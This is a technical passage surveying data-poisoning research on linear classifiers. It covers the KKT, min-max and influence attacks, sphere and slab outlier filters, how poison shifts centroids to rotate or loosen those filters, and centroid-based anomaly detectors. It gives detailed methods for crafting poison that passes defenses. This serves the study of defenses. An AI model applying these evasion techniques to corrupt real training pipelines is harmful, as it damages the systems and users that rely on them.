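The KKT attack avoids this calculation by splitting the problem in two. The attacker first chooses the weights they want the defender to learn, called decoy parameters, and then looks for poison that produces them. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe when a point is the solution to an optimization problem.

Good decoy parameters have a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. If their clean loss were high, an attacker with a 3% budget could not make the defender choose them over weights that fit the clean data better. To find candidates, Koh and colleagues took test examples that the clean model fitted poorly, flipped their labels and added several copies to the clean data. A model trained on this mixture learns some of the flipped labels, which raises its test error.

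They also show that the decoy's average clean loss can exceed the clean model's by at most the clean model's average loss on the flipped examples, multiplied by the ratio of the flipped set's size to the clean set's. If the flipped set is 10% as large as the clean set and the clean model's average loss on it is 0.5, the difference is at most 0.05. The loss on the flipped examples should be low because the clean model disagreed with their original labels.

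Once the attacker has decoy parameters θ*, the pushes have to cancel at θ*. For an SVM, this gives the problem:

minimize ‖g_c − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ + λθ*‖² over x₊ and x₋ in F

Here g_c is the average gradient of the clean loss at θ*, and λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The attacker places a budget of ε₊ at x₊ with label + and a budget of ε₋ at x₋ with label −. Both points must have a margin of at most 1 under θ*, because points with a larger margin add nothing to the gradient. If the minimum is zero, the defender learns exactly θ*.

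With ε₊ and ε₋ fixed, this problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best pair of points. Koh and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the budget between the labels for each of 48 sets of decoy parameters on Enron and 18 on IMDB. They also required the poison to have a low loss under the decoy parameters. If the attack works, the defender's weights will be close to the decoy parameters, so the poison should pass the loss filter too.

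The attacker doesn't have to reach the decoy parameters exactly. Aiming for very damaging parameters and falling short sometimes caused more errors than exactly reaching less damaging ones.

### The min-max attack

The min-max attack builds on the 2017 online algorithm, which repeatedly adds the point with the highest loss under the current weights among those the filter accepts. That algorithm maximizes the combined loss on clean and poisoned points, so it can add poisoned points that don't increase the loss on the clean points, such as the copies of the origin in the worked certificate.

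This problem is worst when the budget is small. If no weights fit both the clean data and the poison, the model gets the lowest training loss by fitting the clean data and ignoring the poison. The test error then stays low, and the poison has such a high loss that the loss filter can remove it.

Koh and colleagues fixed this by requiring every poisoned point to have a loss of at most τ under a set of decoy parameters. With τ below 1, the attacker can no longer place points at the origin, where the loss is always 1. In each round, the attack adds a point that the current model fits badly but the decoy fits well, so training moves the weights toward the decoy. On Enron, the loss filter held the error to 10.0% against the attack without this requirement.

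The attack chooses a label in each round, so it does not need to try different ways of dividing the budget. This is a large advantage with more than two classes. Koh and colleagues show that k(k − 1) distinct points suffice for an SVM with k classes, or 90 for the ten digits in MNIST. Trying every way of dividing a budget among that many points would take far too long.

The main limitation of the min-max attack is that it uses training loss as a substitute for test loss, so it works only as an indiscriminate attack. The influence and KKT attacks can also target particular test examples.

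### Keeping rounded word counts inside the sphere

For text, all three attacks choose fractional word counts and then round them at random. Rounding can move a document far outside the sphere, as the earlier example with 10,000 words showed.

Rounding increases the distance because the average of a squared count is larger than the square of its average. For example, a count of 0.1 rounds to 1 a tenth of the time and to 0 otherwise, so its average square is 0.1 rather than 0.01. Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for the extra distance by placing the fractional points inside a smaller sphere, which restricted the attack more than necessary.

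Koh and colleagues instead limited the average squared distance of the rounded point, written x̂:

E‖x̂ − μ_y‖² = (sum of f(x_i) over all words) − 2x·μ_y + ‖μ_y‖² ≤ r_y²

Here f(x_i) is the average square of the count x_i after rounding. When x_i is between the whole numbers k and k + 1, f(x_i) equals (2k + 1)x_i − k(k + 1). Because f is piecewise linear, the limit becomes a set of linear constraints that a solver can handle efficiently.

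In the example with 10,000 words, the centroid is close to zero and f(x_i) equals x_i for any count between 0 and 1. The new limit therefore reduces the allowed total from 1,000 words to 100, the same total as in the best document with whole-number counts.

The limit applies to the average, so some rounded documents will still fall outside the sphere. Rounding also breaks up clusters. If each of the 10,000 words has a count of 0.01, two rounded copies will each contain about 100 words but share only about one, so they will be about 14 units apart. To restore some clustering, Koh and colleagues used each rounded document two or three times. The linear constraints also help because they tend to give counts already close to whole numbers.

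On Enron, the new distance limit raised the influence attack's error by a few percentage points. Without either the new limit or clustering, the attack could not push the error above 11%, because the loss and singular-value filters removed many of the poisoned points.

### Results at a 3% budget

The table gives the test error for each attack. The dashes mark combinations outside the main experiments.

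| Dataset | No poison | Influence | KKT | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 2.9% | 18.3% | 22.5% | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 11.9% | too slow | 27.8% | 29% |
| Dogfish | 1.3% | 8% | – | – |
| MNIST-1-7 | 0.7% | little change | – | – |
| MNIST, ten digits | 7.5% | – | – | 13.7–15.2% |

On ten-digit MNIST, the error was 13.7% with the loss filter and 15.2% with the sphere. The attacks on Enron and IMDB computed F once from the clean data. On Dogfish and MNIST-1-7, the influence attack updated F as the poison moved the centroids.

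Updating F also strengthened the influence attack on Enron, but it is unclear by how much. The error without updating was 18.3%. Koh and colleagues give the error with updating as 21% in their text and 23% in a figure caption. They also describe the gain as a few percentage points, which fits either value.

The 1.2-percentage-point difference between the KKT and min-max attacks on Enron means little, because it is only about 12 of the 1,035 test e-mails and random rounding makes the results vary. The attacks differ much more in speed. To reach 17% error on Enron, the influence attack took 286 minutes with a graphics processor, while the KKT attack took 27 seconds without one. The min-max attack took 28 minutes to process its first set of decoy parameters, which gave 23.0% error.

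The sphere and slab each did poorly on the two text datasets, letting through enough poison to raise the error about eightfold on Enron and more than double it on IMDB. Running both filters together would probably not have helped much, because the attacker had already placed the poison inside both. Suya and colleagues later did more damage on Enron with the sphere and slab in place, so these errors are not upper limits.

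These attacks succeed partly because the defender minimizes a convex loss. If the defender could directly minimize the number of training mistakes, a 3% budget could raise the error on the clean training data by at most 3 percentage points. Even if the original weights misclassified all the poison, they would make at most εn additional mistakes on the combined data, and the defender would choose other weights only if they made no more mistakes in total. By comparison, the min-max attack added almost 21 points of test error on Enron. But minimizing mistakes directly is computationally hard, and a bounded loss that approximates the number of mistakes would not be convex. Koh and colleagues warn that an attacker might then steer training toward a bad local minimum.

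The image results agree with the 2017 certificates for both datasets. On their own, they would be weak evidence, because gradient ascent can miss stronger attacks.

### Attackers who know less

All the results above assume that the attacker knows the test set, the strength of the penalty on large weights, and how the defender trains the model. Koh and colleagues used the Enron dataset to test what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

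When the attacker had to use the clean training data instead of the test set, all three attacks became weaker but still did serious damage.

| Attack | Error when the test set is known | Error when it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | about 22.5% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The influence attack lost the most, probably because it directly tailors the poison to the particular test examples. The KKT and min-max attacks use the test set mainly to find decoy parameters. An attacker with a separate sample from the same source would probably get better results than these.

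The attacks also remained effective against every filter except the loss filter when the defender's training changed. In one test, the defender passed over the data only once instead of fully minimizing the loss. In the other, the defender used logistic regression, although the attacker had planned for an SVM. The loss filter greatly reduced the damage in both tests because it depends on the model the defender learns, which the attacker has to predict accurately. The sphere and slab remove the same points regardless of the training method, since they depend only on where the points are.

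A defender could exploit this by keeping the training method secret and using a loss filter. But an attacker who expects that can set a stricter limit on the poison's loss, as Koh and colleagues recommend.

### Why a stronger penalty on large weights can backfire

Penalizing large weights limits how much any single point can change the model, but Koh and colleagues found that stronger penalties generally raised the test error of poisoned models under the sphere filter. They created attacks on Enron for a penalty of λ = 0.09 and then varied the defender's penalty from 0.009 to 0.9.

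The sphere filter does not depend on the trained weights, so the same poison passed it at every setting. The change in error must therefore come from how the model fits the data. Koh and colleagues explain that a heavily penalized model has trouble fitting both the clean and the poisoned points.

For example, suppose the clean data lie at (1, 0) with label + and at (−1, 0) with label −, and the attacker adds a point at (1, 0.5) with label −. The weights (1, 0) fit the clean data with no loss but misclassify the poison. The weights (1, −4) fit all the points with no loss, because the clean points have a second feature of zero and the second weight doesn't affect them. But these weights are about four times as long, so a strong penalty on length rules them out. The model then has some loss on the clean points, the poison or both.

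The same reasoning suggests that these attacks don't depend on overfitting. If they did, a stronger penalty should have reduced the damage. Some of the rise in error may occur because a strong enough penalty makes a model less accurate even without poison.

Reducing the penalty is not a dependable defense either. At λ = 0.009, the influence attack caused less than 10% error under the sphere filter, but the min-max attack still caused 22%. A weaker penalty also makes the 2017 certificates less reliable, because it allows larger weights.

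The finding may not apply to small datasets. Koh and colleagues note that Demontis and colleagues reported the opposite in 2019, with attacks on image classifiers doing more damage when the penalty was weaker. Those experiments used no filter and had few training images relative to the number of features, such as 500 images for a pair of digits. With so few images, overfitting is a much greater danger.

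### Filtering points that are too close

The sphere removes points that are too far from a centroid. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) tested their Mean Distance Threshold filter, which removes points that are too close to the centroid of the opposite class.

The filter targets Beta Poisoning, an attack that Cinà and colleagues proposed in 2021. The attacker blends several examples from one class into a highly typical member of that class and gives it the other class's label. Many of the poisoned points therefore lie close together near the centroid of the class they were blended from. Gulciftci and Gursoy measure distance from that centroid because the poison does not affect it. The sphere uses the centroid of the class whose label the poison carries, which the poison does move.

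The experiments used two pairs of classes, the digits 4 and 6 from MNIST and photographs of airplanes and ships from CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 20%. The filter identified every poisoned point and removed no clean ones on either dataset. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-100, a more complex image collection, it correctly classified 99.4% of the points as clean or poisoned. It found 98.3% of the poisoned points, and 98.3% of the points it flagged were poisoned.

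Blended points are easy to spot because ordinary points rarely lie near any centroid when there are many features. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, clean points are about 10 units from their own centroid and 10.8 from the opposite one, while a blended point could be almost at the opposite centroid. The sphere would keep that point because the centroids are only 4 units apart and the radius is about 10. The slab would reject it because the slab allows only 0.3 units of movement along the centroid line. Gulciftci and Gursoy did not test either filter.

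The researchers got the perfect scores by choosing the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which points are poisoned. A defender would also need to know which label the attacker is using. If the attacker adds poison to both classes, neither centroid is clean.

The filter also has no outer limit, so a defender would still need something like the sphere to reject distant points. The region accepted by both would be a ball with a hole in it, which isn't convex, so the two-point theorem would no longer apply and the worst accepted point would be harder to find.

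A second filter from Gulciftci and Gursoy is more relevant to the clustered attacks of 2018. It removes points that are unusually close to their neighbours, whereas the nearest-neighbour filter that those attacks evaded removes points that are unusually far away. It also scored perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. By default, it averages the distance to the nearest 10% of the dataset, which works when more than 10% of the dataset is poisoned. With a 3% budget, most of those neighbours would be clean points, so the defender would probably have to use a smaller neighbourhood.

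Neither filter has been tested against an attacker who tries to evade it, and Gulciftci and Gursoy leave such attacks for future work. An attacker could respond to the distance rule simply by adding ordinary variation to each blended point. In the example with 10,000 features, this would move the poison about 10 units from the opposite centroid, leaving a gap of less than 1 unit between the poisoned and clean points.

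### Stealthy poison in regression

The 2018 attacker places poison anywhere inside the expected limits of the filter. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, consider an attacker who does not know the defense and so treats the risk of detection as a cost. The attacker maximizes:

α × (the model's error on validation data) − (1 − α) × (the risk of detection)

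At α = 1, the attacker cares only about damage. Lower values of α keep the poison closer to what a model trained on clean data would predict. The risk is the product of the poison's losses under two copies of that model, one shifted up and one shifted down by the model's typical error.

The experiments used linear regression on four datasets, including loan interest rates and Boston house prices, and tested three defenses. Trim keeps the points with the smallest errors, Huber regression gives large errors less weight, and Sever removes points with an unusual effect on training. Without any defense, the stealthier attacks did less damage. But at α = 0.1, the stealthiest setting, most of the defenses gave a higher test error than no defense.

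A defense can make poisoning worse. In one illustration, the poison lies so close to the clean data that Trim keeps all the poison and removes clean points instead, which increases the poison's influence.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not test a filter based on distance from a centroid, so applying their results to the sphere and slab is an inference. The loss of clean points should also occur with these defenses, as the earlier removal count for IMDB suggests. The finding that a defense can be worse than no defense applies less well. If the attacker has already chosen poison points inside the sphere, the filter can only remove clean points, and dropping it might help. But an attacker who knows there is no sphere can put the poison much further from the centroid and do far more damage.

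The budgets also differ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker who finds a flaw in one sensor can often exploit it in many identical devices with little extra effort. Such an attacker can use many slightly altered points instead of a few extreme ones. In their tests, some defenses helped against the most damaging attacks only while the poison made up less than about 15% of the data. The same strategy could also work against the sphere and slab, because more accepted points can move the centroids further.

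## How poisoned centroids weaken the filters

The sphere and slab use centroids to find the poison, but a defender without clean data has to compute those centroids from data that include the poison. An attacker can therefore use the same points both to mislead the classifier and to move the limits that the points must satisfy. At a 3% budget, the attackers of 2018 could mostly ignore the poison's effect on the limits, but at 30% that effect determines whether the attack succeeds.

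### How far a centroid moves

Suppose a class makes up a share p of the clean data. The attacker adds poison to that class equal to a share π of the clean data, all at one location x. The defender's estimate of the centroid is then a weighted average of the clean centroid μ and the poison:

μ̂ = (pμ + πx)/(p + π)

The centroid moves a fraction a = π/(p + π) of the way to x. If the two classes are the same size and one class receives all the poison, p is 0.5 and π equals the budget ε. A 3% budget then moves the centroid 5.7% of the way to x, and a 30% budget moves it 37.5% of the way. The same budget moves the centroid of a smaller class farther. Spam makes up 30% of the Enron e-mails, so a 3% budget moves the spam centroid 9.1% of the way.

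The sphere limits how far x can be from the estimated centroid, so it also moves when the poison shifts that centroid. After the shift, the poison is only (1 − a) times as far from the estimated centroid as from the clean one. With a fixed radius r, the poison can therefore lie up to r(1 + π/p) from the clean centroid and move the estimated centroid by up to rπ/p. When p = 1/2, this maximum shift is 0.06r at a 3% budget and 0.6r at 30%.

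### The effect on a line

The earlier example shows what this does to the slab. Keep only the first feature, so that the centroids are at 2 and −2, with r = 3.5 and s = 8 held fixed. The attacker puts all the poison in the + class, d units from its centroid in the direction of the − class. The estimated + centroid is then at 2 − ad. The poison lies (1 − a)d from it, and the gap between the two centroids shrinks from 4 to 4 − ad. The two filters accept the poison if

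Sphere: (1 − a)d ≤ 3.5

Slab: (1 − a)d × |4 − ad| ≤ 8

With clean centroids, a is zero and the slab allows d = 2. By poisoning the centroids, the attacker reduces both factors in the slab score. The table gives the largest d that each filter allows.

| Budget | Movement toward the poison | Slab limit on d | Sphere limit on d | Furthest accepted position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 |
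| 3% | 5.7% | 2.19 | 3.71 | −0.19 |
| 10% | 16.7% | 2.70 | 4.2 | −0.70 |
| 20% | 28.6% | 3.87 | 4.9 | −1.87 |
| 30% | 37.5% | 13.2 | 5.6 | −3.6 |

The slab stops working at a poisoning budget between 20% and 30%. At 30%, the slab score first peaks at 6.7 when d = 5.3, then falls to zero at d = 10.7, where the estimated + centroid coincides with the − centroid. The slab rejects nothing until d reaches about 13.2, after the centroids have swapped sides. Only the sphere still limits the attacker, and it allows d up to 5.6, which puts the poison at −3.6, well beyond the − centroid.

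The highest score the poison can reach before the centroids meet is D²p/(4π), where D is the distance between the clean centroids. If this maximum is below the slab threshold, the slab removes no poison in this range. In this example, that requires a budget of 25%. The sphere becomes the tighter of the two limits at a slightly smaller budget, about 24.5%.

With poisoned centroids, the slab also no longer rejects every + point to the left of zero. When the centroids were clean, that rejection meant no accepted point could push the first weight down. At a 30% budget, poison at −3.6 pushes it down with a strength of 1.08 per clean point. This particular classifier still withstands the attack because the clean points push the weight up with a strength of 2, but the slab no longer guarantees that result.

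### How the slab turns

With more than one feature, the attacker can also rotate the slab, because moving one centroid sideways changes the direction of the line between the two centroids.

In the earlier two-feature example, the clean centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Suppose the attacker puts 30% poison labelled + at (−0.94, 4.77). With clean centroids, both filters would reject this point, because it is 5.6 units from the + centroid and has a slab score of 11.8. But the poison moves the estimated + centroid to (0.90, 1.79), which turns the line between the centroids by 32 degrees. The poison is now 3.5 units from the estimated + centroid, just inside the sphere. Its displacement from that centroid is at right angles to the new line, so its slab score is zero and even a very narrow slab would accept it.

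With many features, the attacker needs a much smaller budget to turn the slab, because the radius can be several times the distance between the centroids. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the radius was 10, the centroids were 4 units apart, and a slab set at three standard deviations let poison move 0.3 units toward the opposite class. A 3% budget can move one centroid by 0.6 units, enough to turn the line between the centroids by 8.5 degrees. If the attacker puts the poison near the edge of the sphere and almost at right angles to the clean centroid line, the turned slab lets it move 1.9 units toward the opposite class, about six times as far as before. The sphere's limit grows by only 6%. At a 30% budget, the attacker can bring the two estimated centroids almost together, and the slab then lets poison move 11.1 units toward the opposite class.

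These calculations hold the thresholds fixed, as Steinhardt and colleagues do in their analysis. Recomputing the radius as a percentile of the mixed data would not help in this example, because the centroid moves away from the clean points as it moves toward the poison, and this increases the radius. With a 30% budget and poison 20 units from the clean centroid, twice as far as a typical clean point, the estimated centroid moves 7.5 units. The poison and a typical clean point are then both 12.5 units from it (for the clean point, the square root of 10² + 7.5²), so the sphere cannot separate them.

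### MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish with poisoned centroids

Steinhardt and colleagues repeated their two image experiments with a defender who computed the centroids from the clean and poisoned data together. The table compares the results with those for the oracle filters at the same 30% budget.

| Dataset | Clean error | Highest error, clean centroids | Error, poisoned centroids | Test hinge loss before and after |
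|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | 4% | 40% | 0.03 to 0.69 |
| Dogfish | 1% | 4% | 22% | 0.05 to 0.59 |

The poisoned model is not much better than random guessing, which would get about half of the MNIST-1-7 images wrong. Its error is also far above the 7% limit certified for clean centroids. That limit does not apply when the attacker can move the filter.

The attack on MNIST-1-7 worked much as in the two-feature example. Almost all the poison was at one location. It shifted the centroid of the class it was labelled as and rotated the slab, which let the attacker place the poison far beyond the opposite class's centroid. Steinhardt and colleagues add that the sphere alone could not filter out the attack.

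Smaller budgets did much less damage. At budgets of up to 5%, the highest training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, and the results on Dogfish were similar. A loss of 0.12 still allows up to 12% error on the clean training images. Steinhardt and colleagues call MNIST-1-7 safe at these budgets, which is fair compared with 40% error, but the guarantee is already weaker than with the oracle filters' clean centroids, where the bound was 0.07 with six times as much poison.

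### A bound for a filter that moves

With a fixed filter, the worst attack on given weights can put all the poisoned points at a single location. When the centroids depend on the poison, moving one point changes the limits on all the others. These attacks are therefore harder to bound, because the researcher has to choose all the points jointly.

Steinhardt and colleagues make this manageable in four steps:

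1. They replace the list of εn points with a probability distribution, so that any fraction of the poison can be at a given location. Every location in use must pass the filter that the whole distribution produces.
2. They show that, for given weights θ, the worst distribution needs at most four locations.
3. They fix the share of the poison at each location and find the best four locations with a semidefinite program.
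4. They draw many sets of shares at random and keep the one that gives the highest loss.

Each label has two of the four locations. In each pair, one point has a margin below 1 and adds to the loss. The other has a margin of 1 or more and adds no loss, so it helps the attacker only by moving the centroid. The attacker can always merge two points of the same kind and label at their weighted average, much as in the two-point theorem described earlier, because this changes neither the centroid nor the total loss.

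The third step works because the locations matter only through their inner products, such as θ·x. Seven vectors are involved: the four locations, the two clean centroids and θ. With the shares fixed, each estimated centroid is a fixed combination of these vectors, so every squared distance, slab score and margin is a linear function of the inner products. A 7 × 7 matrix holds these inner products in 28 distinct entries, six of which are already known because they involve only the clean centroids and θ. The program searches over the other 22 while keeping the matrix positive semidefinite, which guarantees that real vectors with those inner products exist. On MNIST-1-7, these 22 numbers replace the 3,136 coordinates of four images.

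The four shares add up to 1, so only three can vary freely, and random sampling can cover the possible combinations fairly densely. But sampling can miss the worst combination, so the computed value may be slightly below the true maximum and is not a guaranteed upper bound.

More seriously, the attack is no longer guaranteed to come close to the bound, because a mixture of two attacks that each pass the filters may not pass. In the two-feature example, both filters accept 30% poison placed at (−0.94, 4.77) or at its mirror image, (−0.94, −4.77). If the attacker puts half at each point, the shifts in the second feature cancel. The estimated centroid then moves only to (0.90, 0), which is 5.1 units from each half of the poison, so the sphere rejects all of it.

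Steinhardt and colleagues therefore run the same online algorithm without the guarantee. In each round, they draw εn points from the distribution it produces to form a candidate attack, and they keep the candidate that does the most damage. They report that this often gives good bounds and attacks in practice. The 40% error is the measured result of a particular attack, so it does not depend on any guarantee.

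### Refitting the filter at 3% and at 30%

Koh and colleagues examined the same weakness with their influence attack and concluded that a 3% budget barely moves the centroids. Their evidence is that refitting the filter after each step added only a few percentage points of error on Enron.

They also explain why the attacker's gain is limited. Refitting mainly helps the attacker turn the slab, because the sphere's region is harder to change. The attacker can therefore add at most the error that the slab was preventing, which on Enron was only a few points. A small gain on Enron could mean either that the centroids hardly move or that they move but the slab matters little. The result may not extend to other data, since in the example with 10,000 features, a shift that was small relative to the radius loosened the slab considerably.

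MNIST-1-7 is a better test because the slab matters much more on that dataset. With a 30% budget, the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points without refitting and by 7.5 points with refitting. The semidefinite attack of 2017 had raised the error by 39 points with the same budget.

Koh and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen poor step sizes or starting points, or that step-by-step methods may be unsuited to large budgets. The second explanation fits the geometry of the two-feature example, where the best location for the poison passes the filters only because all the poison is there. An attacker who starts with scattered points has to move them together while the filters' limits keep changing.

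Differences in the set-up may also explain part of the gap. The influence attack kept every pixel between 0 and 1. The semidefinite program uses only inner products, so it cannot impose this limit, and its poison on MNIST-1-7 may not be valid images. An attacker who had to submit valid images might not reach 40%. The pixel limit doesn't affect the 22% on Dogfish, whose features can take any value. The influence attack also divided the poison between the two labels in proportion to the size of the opposite class, which is roughly in half on MNIST-1-7. The 2017 attack put nearly all of its poison in one place. In the example on a line, dividing a 30% budget equally reduces the furthest accepted distance from 5.6 to 4.55.

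### Points the attacker is willing to lose

In both studies, all the poison must pass the filter. This requirement doesn't weaken the attack when the filter is fixed, but when the defender computes the centroids from the training data, a rejected point can still help the attacker because the average already includes it.

In the procedure Koh and colleagues describe, the defender computes the centroids, then removes outliers, and does not recompute the centroids. Even if the sphere removes a very distant point from the training set, the filter has already used the centroid that the point moved. This conflicts with their argument that a single such point cannot move a centroid arbitrarily because the sphere would remove it.

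For example, take a class of 900 clean points, all within 10 units of their centroid, and an equally large opposite class. A 3% budget allows 54 poisoned points. The attacker places them all in one direction from the centroid, 53 of them 150 units away and the last about 87,000 units away. This moves the estimated centroid about 100 units the same way. The clean points are then roughly 90 to 110 units from it, and the 53 poisoned points are 50 units from it. A filter that discards the most distant 5% removes the one extreme point and 46 or so clean points. It keeps the 53 poisoned points, although they are 15 times as far from the clean centroid as any clean point. The slab doesn't help, because its direction now runs almost straight toward the poisoned points, and the clean points have higher scores along it.

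This attack needs features with no upper limit, such as the Dogfish features or raw word counts. It would not work on MNIST-1-7 if the defender enforced the pixel range. Neither study tested it, and the 2017 bound for poisoned centroids does not cover it, because that bound applies only to attacks in which every poisoned point passes the filters.

### Earlier work on moving a centroid

Security researchers studied a version of this problem in intrusion detectors before anyone proposed the sphere and slab. The detector they studied represents normal network traffic by the average of past examples and raises an alarm at anything more than a distance r from that average, which makes it a sphere filter with one class and no slab. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a particular malicious request sends harmless-looking traffic that moves the center toward that request.

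The detector adds a new example to the average only if the example falls inside the current sphere, so the attacker can't use one extreme point to move the center far and has to move it in small steps. The attacker moves the center furthest toward the target by sending a point on the edge of the current sphere, in the direction of the target. Each such point moves the center by the sphere's radius r divided by the number of points in the average.

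Nelson and Joseph analyzed this attack in 2006 for a detector that remembers all its data. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, give another proof of their result and extend it. Write D_i for the distance the center has moved toward the target after i attack points, measured in radii, and n for the number of clean points at the start. Each attack point makes the average harder to move, so the steps shrink from 1/n to 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on. Their sum gives the bound

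D_i ≤ ln(1 + i/n), or equivalently i ≥ n(e^D − 1) to move the center by D radii

Moving the center by one radius takes at least 1.7 attack points per original clean point, and moving it by five radii takes 147. The number of attack points required grows exponentially with the distance, which looks reassuring for the defender.

Kloft and Laskov point out that a detector with unlimited memory cannot adapt when normal traffic changes. Real detectors tend to keep a fixed number of points, n, and drop an old one for each new one. The steps then stop shrinking. If the detector in effect removes an average point each time, the displacement is

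D_i = i/n

so five radii take only five attack points per clean point. Dropping a random point gives the same result on average, and dropping the oldest behaves similarly. Dropping the point nearest to the new one might seem safer, because it keeps the stored data varied. In simulations that started with 100 points, the center still moved at a steady rate under this rule, and it moved faster as the number of features rose from 2 to 100. With many features, the rule was even less secure than removing an average point.

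### When clean data keep arriving

All these results assume that the attacker sends every new point. A filter for training data faces a mixture, so the most relevant result of Kloft and Laskov concerns an attacker who controls only a share ν of the incoming data. The attacker's points push the center outward, while the clean points pull it back toward its original position. On average, each new point changes the displacement as follows:

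E(D_{i+1}) = (1 − (1 − ν)/n) E(D_i) + ν/n

The two effects balance at a displacement of ν/(1 − ν) radii, and the expected displacement never exceeds this limit, however long the attack lasts. This limit is 0.053 radii if the attacker controls 5% of the data, 0.25 at 20%, and 1 at 50%. In a simulation with ν at 5%, a memory of 100,000 points and 500,000 updates, the center followed the predicted curve closely.

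The formula for a training set filtered all at once gives the same answer. The poison's share of its class is ν = π/(p + π), so ν/(1 − ν) equals π/p, and the largest shift is rπ/p. At a 30% budget with all the poison in one of two equal classes, ν is 37.5% and both calculations give 0.6 radii. They agree only if every poisoned point passes the filter. The online detector enforces this by ignoring the points it rejects, while a filter that averages everything first includes them in the centroid.

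The bound also assumes that the detector accepts every clean point. As the center moves, some clean points fall outside the sphere and stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore consider a detector that returns to a safe earlier state if it starts to reject more than a share α of the clean data. Assuming that the clean data are symmetric along the attacker's chosen direction, the bound becomes

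E(D) ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an intrusion detector, α must be very small, because every rejected clean point is a false alarm. With ν at 5%, raising α from 0 to 1% raises the bound only from 0.053 to 0.063. Filters for training data discard far more clean points. At a 3% budget with all the poison in one of two equal classes, the bound is 0.06 radii if the filter keeps every clean point, 0.12 if α is 5%, and 0.51 if α is 30%. The last figure may be much higher than any real shift, but the guarantee is of little use for a filter as strict as those suggested in 2017.

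Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed, partly because an attacker could also poison a radius computed from the data. The percentile rule computes the radius from the data, so it is vulnerable to this attack.

Their bounds are also in radii, which suits an intrusion detector because a shift of 0.6 radii will not reach an attacker's target several radii away. For a classifier, the shift should be compared with the gap between the two classes, which may be much smaller than the radius. In the example with 10,000 features, 0.6 radii is 6 units and the classes are only 4 units apart. A shift that would leave most intrusions detectable can therefore move one class's centroid past the other's.

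## Obtaining centroids the attacker cannot move

To stop the poison from moving the centroids, a defender can either compute them from examples the attacker could not touch, or use the mixed data but replace the average with an estimator that a minority of bad points can move only a little. Steinhardt and colleagues called for outlier removal that is itself robust to attack. They knew of theoretical work on such estimators but objected that its guarantees described behavior on very large samples and gave no useful error figures for a particular dataset.

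### Centroids from a trusted sample

Suppose the defender vets m examples of a class before the attacker can contribute, and uses their average as the centroid. The average of a finite sample misses the true centroid by a typical distance of

√(tr Σ / m)

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all the features. With 784 features of variance 1 and 100 trusted points, the error is √7.84, or 2.8. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, note that no estimator can improve on this rate when the features are independent and normally distributed.

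An error of 2.8 hardly affects the sphere, because a typical clean point is 28 units from the true centroid and 28.1 from the estimated one. The typical clean distance is √(tr Σ), and the error with m trusted points is 1/√m of that distance. For 100 trusted points, this is 10%, regardless of the number of features.

The thresholds need more care. If the defender sets the radius from the same 100 points, it will be slightly too small, because the centroid is the average of those points and so lies closer to them than to new ones. In this example, a radius meant to discard 5% of clean points would discard about 11% of new ones. The defender can avoid this by using half the trusted points for the centroid and the other half for the threshold.

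A filter built this way is fixed before the poison arrives, so the 2017 certificate and its nearly optimal attack apply again, with the estimated centroids in place of the true ones.

### Why the slab needs more trusted points

The slab depends on the line between two estimated centroids, and both estimates have errors. With 100 trusted points per class, the difference between the centroids is off by about 4 units (2.8 × √2). Nearly all of this error is perpendicular to the true line, because the line is only one of 784 directions. If the true centroids are 4 units apart, the estimated line is about 45 degrees off.

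The table shows how the error shrinks as the sample grows. The last column gives how far a point on the edge of the sphere can move toward the opposite class with a slab score of zero. The sphere's radius is 29.2, which discards 5% of clean points.

| Trusted points per class | Error in each centroid | Turn, centroids 20 apart | Turn, centroids 4 apart | Movement allowed, centroids 4 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
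| 100 | 2.8 | 11° | 45° | 20.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 4° | 17° | 8.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1° | 6° | 2.9 |

A slab on the exact line that discarded 5% of clean points would allow only 2 units of movement. When the classes are this close, even 10,000 trusted points per class don't bring the slab near that figure, and MNIST-1-7 has only about 6,500 images per class. The slab's error matters relative to the distance between the classes, which irrelevant features don't increase, while the sphere's matters relative to its radius, which grows with the number of features.

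The attacker can exploit this error by studying the filter, but cannot make it worse, as they could with centroids computed from mixed data.

### Trusted centroids in online learning

Wang and colleagues used trusted centroids in their online-learning experiments against two kinds of attacker. The first sees the whole clean stream, can insert up to K points anywhere in it, and wants the final model to match a chosen target. The second, more realistic attacker knows only the past part of the stream, can act only at preset times, and wants to cause as many errors as possible along the way.

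The guarantee mentioned earlier, for slabs that do not extend past the origin, concerns the first attacker. Write β for μ+ − μ−. If reaching the target means moving the weights against β, no number of accepted points is enough when

s ≤ β·μ+ and s ≤ −β·μ−

If the data are centered so that the origin is midway between the two centroids, both conditions become s ≤ D²/2, where D is the distance between the centroids. The slab must then exclude any point that is more than halfway from its own class's centroid to the other. In the two-dimensional example, D is 4, so the largest safe threshold is 8.

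If the slab extends past the origin for either label, a simple attack can succeed quickly by repeatedly adding points in the direction from the current weights to the target. Halving the permitted distance from the target requires only a fixed number of extra points.

The same attack works against the sphere whenever the radius exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer centroid. With 784 features of variance 1 and centered classes 4 units apart, that distance is 2, while clean points are about 28 units from their centroid. A sphere that keeps any reasonable share of the clean data therefore contains the origin. A slab can end at the origin and still keep 95% of each class.

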